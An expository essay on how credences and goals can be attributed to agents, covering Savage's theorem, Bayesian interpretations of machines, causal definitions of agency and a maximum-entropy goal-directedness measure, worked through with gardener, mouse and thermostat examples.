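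An agent may also have to be uncertain about its own actions. Suppose it evaluates an action by the conditional probability of a good result given that action:

P(good result | action) = P(good result and action) / P(action).

If an agent is already certain that it won't take an action, conditioning on that action means dividing zero by zero. Demski and Garrabrant discuss this problem for agents that know their own programs. Pearl's interventions avoid the division because they set the action instead of conditioning on it, but they require a causal model.

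### Recovering credences from choices

An uncertain agent doesn't need to contain anything like a table of probabilities. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Leonard Savage showed how to recover credences from preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes preference as a relation that orders options. In Savage's theory, the options are acts, which are functions that assign an outcome to each state of the world.

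Suppose a gardener has to decide whether to cover her tomatoes tonight.

| Act | Outcome if there is a frost | Outcome if there is no frost |
|---|---|---|
| Cover the tomatoes | They survive, and she loses ten minutes | They survive, and she loses ten minutes |
| Leave them uncovered | They die | They survive, and she loses no time |

Nothing in this table is random. The weather may already be settled, and each act has a definite result in each case. The gardener is uncertain only about which column applies.

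We can find her credence in a frost by asking which bets she prefers. If she would rather win $100 if there is a frost than if there isn't, she considers a frost more likely than not. For a more precise number, imagine 1,000 numbered tickets, one of which will win $100, and suppose she is indifferent between any two of them. If she prefers the bet on frost to 299 tickets, but prefers 301 tickets to the bet, her credence is between 0.299 and 0.301. A deterministic machine can choose the winning ticket, as long as she has no reason to favour any number.

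Savage's theorem generalizes this method. Its axioms require her to be able to compare any two acts. Another axiom, the sure-thing principle, applies when two acts have the same outcome in some states. Her preference between the acts must then not depend on what that shared outcome is. If her preferences satisfy all the axioms, there are credences P and utilities u such that she always prefers the act f with the higher value of

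Σ P(s) u(f(s)), summed over all states s.

Only one P is suitable, and u is unique apart from its zero point and unit. (The full theorem requires infinitely many states, so the sum becomes an integral.) Savage's theory needs no probabilities at the start, unlike von Neumann and Morgenstern's, which begins with lotteries whose probabilities we already know.

The gardener must have preferences between all acts, meaning all functions from states to outcomes, and this requires a great many hypothetical choices. With only 10 states and 5 outcomes, there are 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 acts and about 48 trillion pairs to compare. Some of these acts are impossible, such as one that has the outcome "frost killed the tomatoes" on a night without frost.

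The gardener makes only one choice tonight, so recovering her credences depends on what she would have chosen in other situations. The theorem therefore relies on counterfactuals instead of chance. It also idealizes her by assuming she can distinguish infinitely many states, which someone with a finite memory can't do.

We could not work out her credences even from all of her choices without assuming that a prize is worth the same to her in every state. Suppose $100 would be twice as useful to her after a frost, because she would have to buy vegetables. With a credence of 0.3 in a frost, she values the two bets in the ratio 0.3 × 2 to 0.7 × 1, or 6 to 7. She would value them in the same ratio if her credence were 6/13, or about 0.46, and money were equally useful with or without a frost. Her choices depend on the product of credence and utility, so we need the assumption to separate the two.

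### Reading a machine's states as beliefs

Savage starts with an agent's preferences, but a physical system such as a thermostat has only states and a rule. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, ask when we can consistently treat such states as beliefs. Their machine receives inputs and changes its state in response. An interpretation assigns a credence to each state and adds a model of how a hidden part of the world produces the inputs. The interpretation is consistent if the new state always represents the credence that Bayes' rule gives after the latest input. For a fixed set of hypotheses, the rule is

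credence in h after input s = P(s | h) × credence in h before / P(s).

One of their examples is a deterministic counter whose state k is the sum of its inputs so far, each of which is +1 or −1. We can interpret k as a credence about which of two coins produces the inputs, one that gives +1 75% of the time or one that gives −1 75% of the time. If the coins are equally likely when k is zero, the credence in the coin that favours +1 is 3ᵏ/(1 + 3ᵏ). At k = 1 this is 0.75. After another +1, Bayes' rule gives (0.75 × 0.75)/(0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25) = 0.9, which is the value the formula gives for k = 2.

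But the counter fits other coins equally well. If each coin favours its side 90% of the time, the credence is 9ᵏ/(1 + 9ᵏ).

| State k | Credence if the coins favour one side 75% of the time | Credence if they favour it 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.999 |

Both interpretations are consistent for every possible sequence of inputs, so nothing in the counter determines whether its credence at k = 1 is 0.75 or 0.9. Virgo and colleagues accept this ambiguity and suggest that something outside the machine, such as its designer's intentions or its evolutionary history, might resolve it.

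Two interpretations of the same state can give different predictions. Another of their machines counts the two inputs separately, with both counts starting at 1. After three inputs of +1 and one of −1, its state is (4, 2). If we interpret the state as uncertainty about a coin that could have any bias, the probability that the next input is +1 is 4/6, or about 0.67. If we look only at the difference between the counts and use the 75% coins, the probability is 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.7.

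The interpretation doesn't depend on the machine's surroundings. Suppose the counter's inputs come from a clock that alternates between +1 and −1. With the 75% coins, the credence swings between 0.5 and 0.75 forever. The machine still applies Bayes' rule correctly, but its model of the world is wrong.

Chance also plays no part, because for machines with finitely many states, the consistency condition depends only on which transitions are possible, not on how likely they are. If every input could lead from any state to any other, the machine would need to have the same credence in every state. The condition does depend on counterfactuals, because it applies to inputs that the machine never receives. A device that ignores its inputs, such as the playback device, can only have beliefs that no input would change.

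Virgo and colleagues call a machine with such an interpretation a reasoner. They suggest it might deserve to be called an agent if the interpretation also included deliberate actions and perhaps goals.

### Adapting when actions have different effects

Kenton and colleagues instead define agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops the water, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

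In the main example, a mouse stands between two squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the square it chose with probability 0.75 and slips to the other with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left gets it with probability 0.3. If we change the setup so that the cheese is usually on the left, and the mouse can learn this, it will start going left.

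Kenton and colleagues represent such changes by giving each variable in a causal model a second variable, called its mechanism, which specifies how the original variable depends on its causes. In the mouse example, the mechanisms are the mouse's decision rule, the slipperiness of the ice and the rule that places the cheese. An experimenter changes one mechanism at a time and checks whether the decision rule changes too.

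The same method can separate ends from means. The mouse adapts to the ice only because its position affects whether it gets the cheese. If we break that connection, changes to the ice no longer affect the mouse's decision, which shows that the mouse's position was only a means of getting the cheese.

The test doesn't need probabilities, although the example uses them. Suppose there is no ice, the cheese is certainly on the right, and the mouse knows this. It goes right, and would go left if we moved the cheese. The proof that the procedure correctly identifies decisions relies on changes like this. It links the decision to the reward by deterministic rules and then reverses the link. The proof assumes that agents maximize expected utility, but when every outcome is certain, this means choosing the best one.

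This definition excludes the feedback thermostat, because it responds to the temperature but not to a change in what its own actions do. Suppose someone rewires the heater so that it cools when it should heat. The thermostat keeps following the same rule, so each step now increases the room's distance from 25 degrees by a tenth. A room that starts at 15 degrees reaches about −1 after ten steps.

But if the designers had known about the reversed heater, they would have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. Similarly, they say a trained policy that can no longer change is generally not an agent, but the system that trains it is, because that system would have produced a different policy in a different environment. Whether something counts as an agent thus depends on where we draw the system's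 boundary, as it does for other interventions.

### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) object that the definition in *Discovering Agents* never specifies what makes a variable a mechanism. We can write the same causal model with or without mechanisms, and the procedure finds an agent only if we include them. They also prefer a graded measure to a yes-or-no answer.

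Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when this helps to predict what it does. It has three steps:

1. Choose a utility function. For each level of expected utility that the system could achieve, find the most random behaviour that achieves it.
2. Of all these behaviours, select the one that best predicts what the system actually does.
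3. Measure how much better its predictions are than those of a uniformly random choice, using the average logarithm of the probability given to the actual action.

Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is on its left or its right, and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction is that it does so with probability 0.8, which gives an average log probability of 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19 nats. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69 nats, the maximum for a choice between two actions.

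A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because the utility function predicts its behaviour just as well. MacDermott and colleagues note that we could give such a mouse a negative score. Rescaling the utilities doesn't affect the measure, and a system always scores zero for a utility function it can't influence.

In a deterministic universe, the figure of 80% has to describe either a collection of trials or someone's ignorance of the mouse. But the mouse's score doesn't fall to zero when we can predict its behaviour perfectly, because we compare the mouse with random choices, not with our expectations.

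The measure depends on how often each situation occurs. We can compare a mouse that always goes to the cheese with one that always goes left.

| Share of trials with the cheese on the left | Mouse that goes to the cheese (nats) | Mouse that always goes left (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| 100% | 0.69 | 0.69 |

If the cheese is always on the left, the two mice behave identically and get the same score, like the two thermostats when both rooms start at 15 degrees. Their scores can differ only if trials with the cheese on the right get some weight. MacDermott and colleagues list this dependence on the distribution of situations as a limitation, and suggest that measuring behaviour under interventions might help.

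They also tested the measure in a simulated grid where an agent has to reach a goal region and avoid a cliff while wind sometimes pushes it off course. An optimal agent scored 37.8 nats when the goal region was one square long, 21.4 with two squares and 16.8 with three. An easier goal gives less evidence that the agent is pursuing it, because more kinds of behaviour succeed. However, the score rose slightly to 18.9 with four squares.

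A search for the utility function that best predicted the behaviour gave scores between 32 and 36 nats for all four lengths. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal predicted its behaviour better than the official one.

As with trivial targets, the measure can become meaningless if any goal is allowed. Any deterministic behaviour gets the maximum score for a utility function that rewards exactly that behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by not letting the goal refer to the system's own actions.

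The approaches need different things from the person who applies them.

| Approach | Chance | Imposed prior | Credences | Counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savage's theorem | No | No | Recovered from preferences | Choices between acts that the agent never faces |
| Virgo and colleagues | No | No | Attributed to the machine, along with a model | Responses to inputs that never arrive |
| Kenton and colleagues | No | Only for factors left out of the model | Only if the agent faces uncertain outcomes | Behaviour if actions had different effects |
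| MacDermott and colleagues | No | Over situations, with random actions as the baseline | No | Results of behaving differently |

### Whether agents need probability or only we do

Suppose a device has to bring a room to 25 degrees in one step and can add either 5 or 15 degrees. The room is at 10 or 20 degrees, but the device's sensor gives the same reading for both. Adding 15 degrees would bring the room to 25 or 35, and adding 5 would bring it to 15 or 25, so either choice is exactly right for one starting temperature and 10 degrees off for the other.

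The argument that probability is essential to agency starts from situations like this. The device has to act the same way in both rooms, and neither action is better in both. Any reason for choosing one action must depend on how much each possibility matters, and its likelihood seems an obvious part of that. Embedded agents can never distinguish all the states of the world, so they can't avoid such choices by becoming more intelligent.

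*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* asks why an artificial intelligence would care about expected utility or probability theory just because academics like them. A standard answer is that inconsistent credences lead to guaranteed losses. Suppose the gardener has a credence of 0.6 in a frost and 0.6 in no frost. She will pay 60 cents for a bet that wins $1 if there is a frost, and 60 cents for a bet that wins $1 if there isn't. She pays $1.20 in total and gets back $1, whatever the weather. This argument doesn't rely on chance, so it applies equally well in a deterministic universe.

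The opposing view is that probability only helps us describe agents. A device hard-wired to add 5 degrees behaves as if the warmer room were more likely, but also as if both rooms were equally likely and overheating were worse than underheating. The wiring fits both descriptions equally well, and we can predict everything the device does without using either.

Savage's theorem doesn't remove this doubt, because it proves only that we can represent certain preferences with credences and utilities. *Bridging expected utility maximization and optimization* notes that arguments for expected utility as the standard of rationality usually rely on such theorems, but it questions what expected utility theory predicts.

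An agent can also avoid guaranteed losses without consistent credences. The gardener could refuse any bet that, combined with her earlier bets, guarantees a loss. She would then buy the first bet and refuse the second. Strong agents also don't need preferences between all possible acts. A chess program can beat any human player while ranking only legal moves.

The device needs some way to settle a conflict between possibilities, but a fixed habit or a worst-case rule can do that, so it is implausible that every agent must contain probabilities. A more defensible claim is that some agents really do have credences and are not just convenient to describe that way.

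Suppose another device stores a number w between 0 and 1, adds 5 degrees if w is above 0.5, and adds 15 otherwise. If we change w in its memory, its behaviour changes as it would if w were its credence that the room is the warmer one. We can't say this of the device with fixed wiring. But w could still represent how bad overheating is, since a higher value would also favour adding less heat.

We can separate these possibilities by looking at what changes w. If w is a credence, it should rise when the device receives evidence that the room is warm, by the amount Bayes' rule requires under some fixed model of the evidence. If overheating becomes worse relative to underheating, w should stay the same and the device should change the threshold of 0.5 instead. For example, if overheating becomes three times as bad as underheating, the device should add 15 degrees only when 3w is less than 1 −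 w, so the threshold should fall to 0.25.
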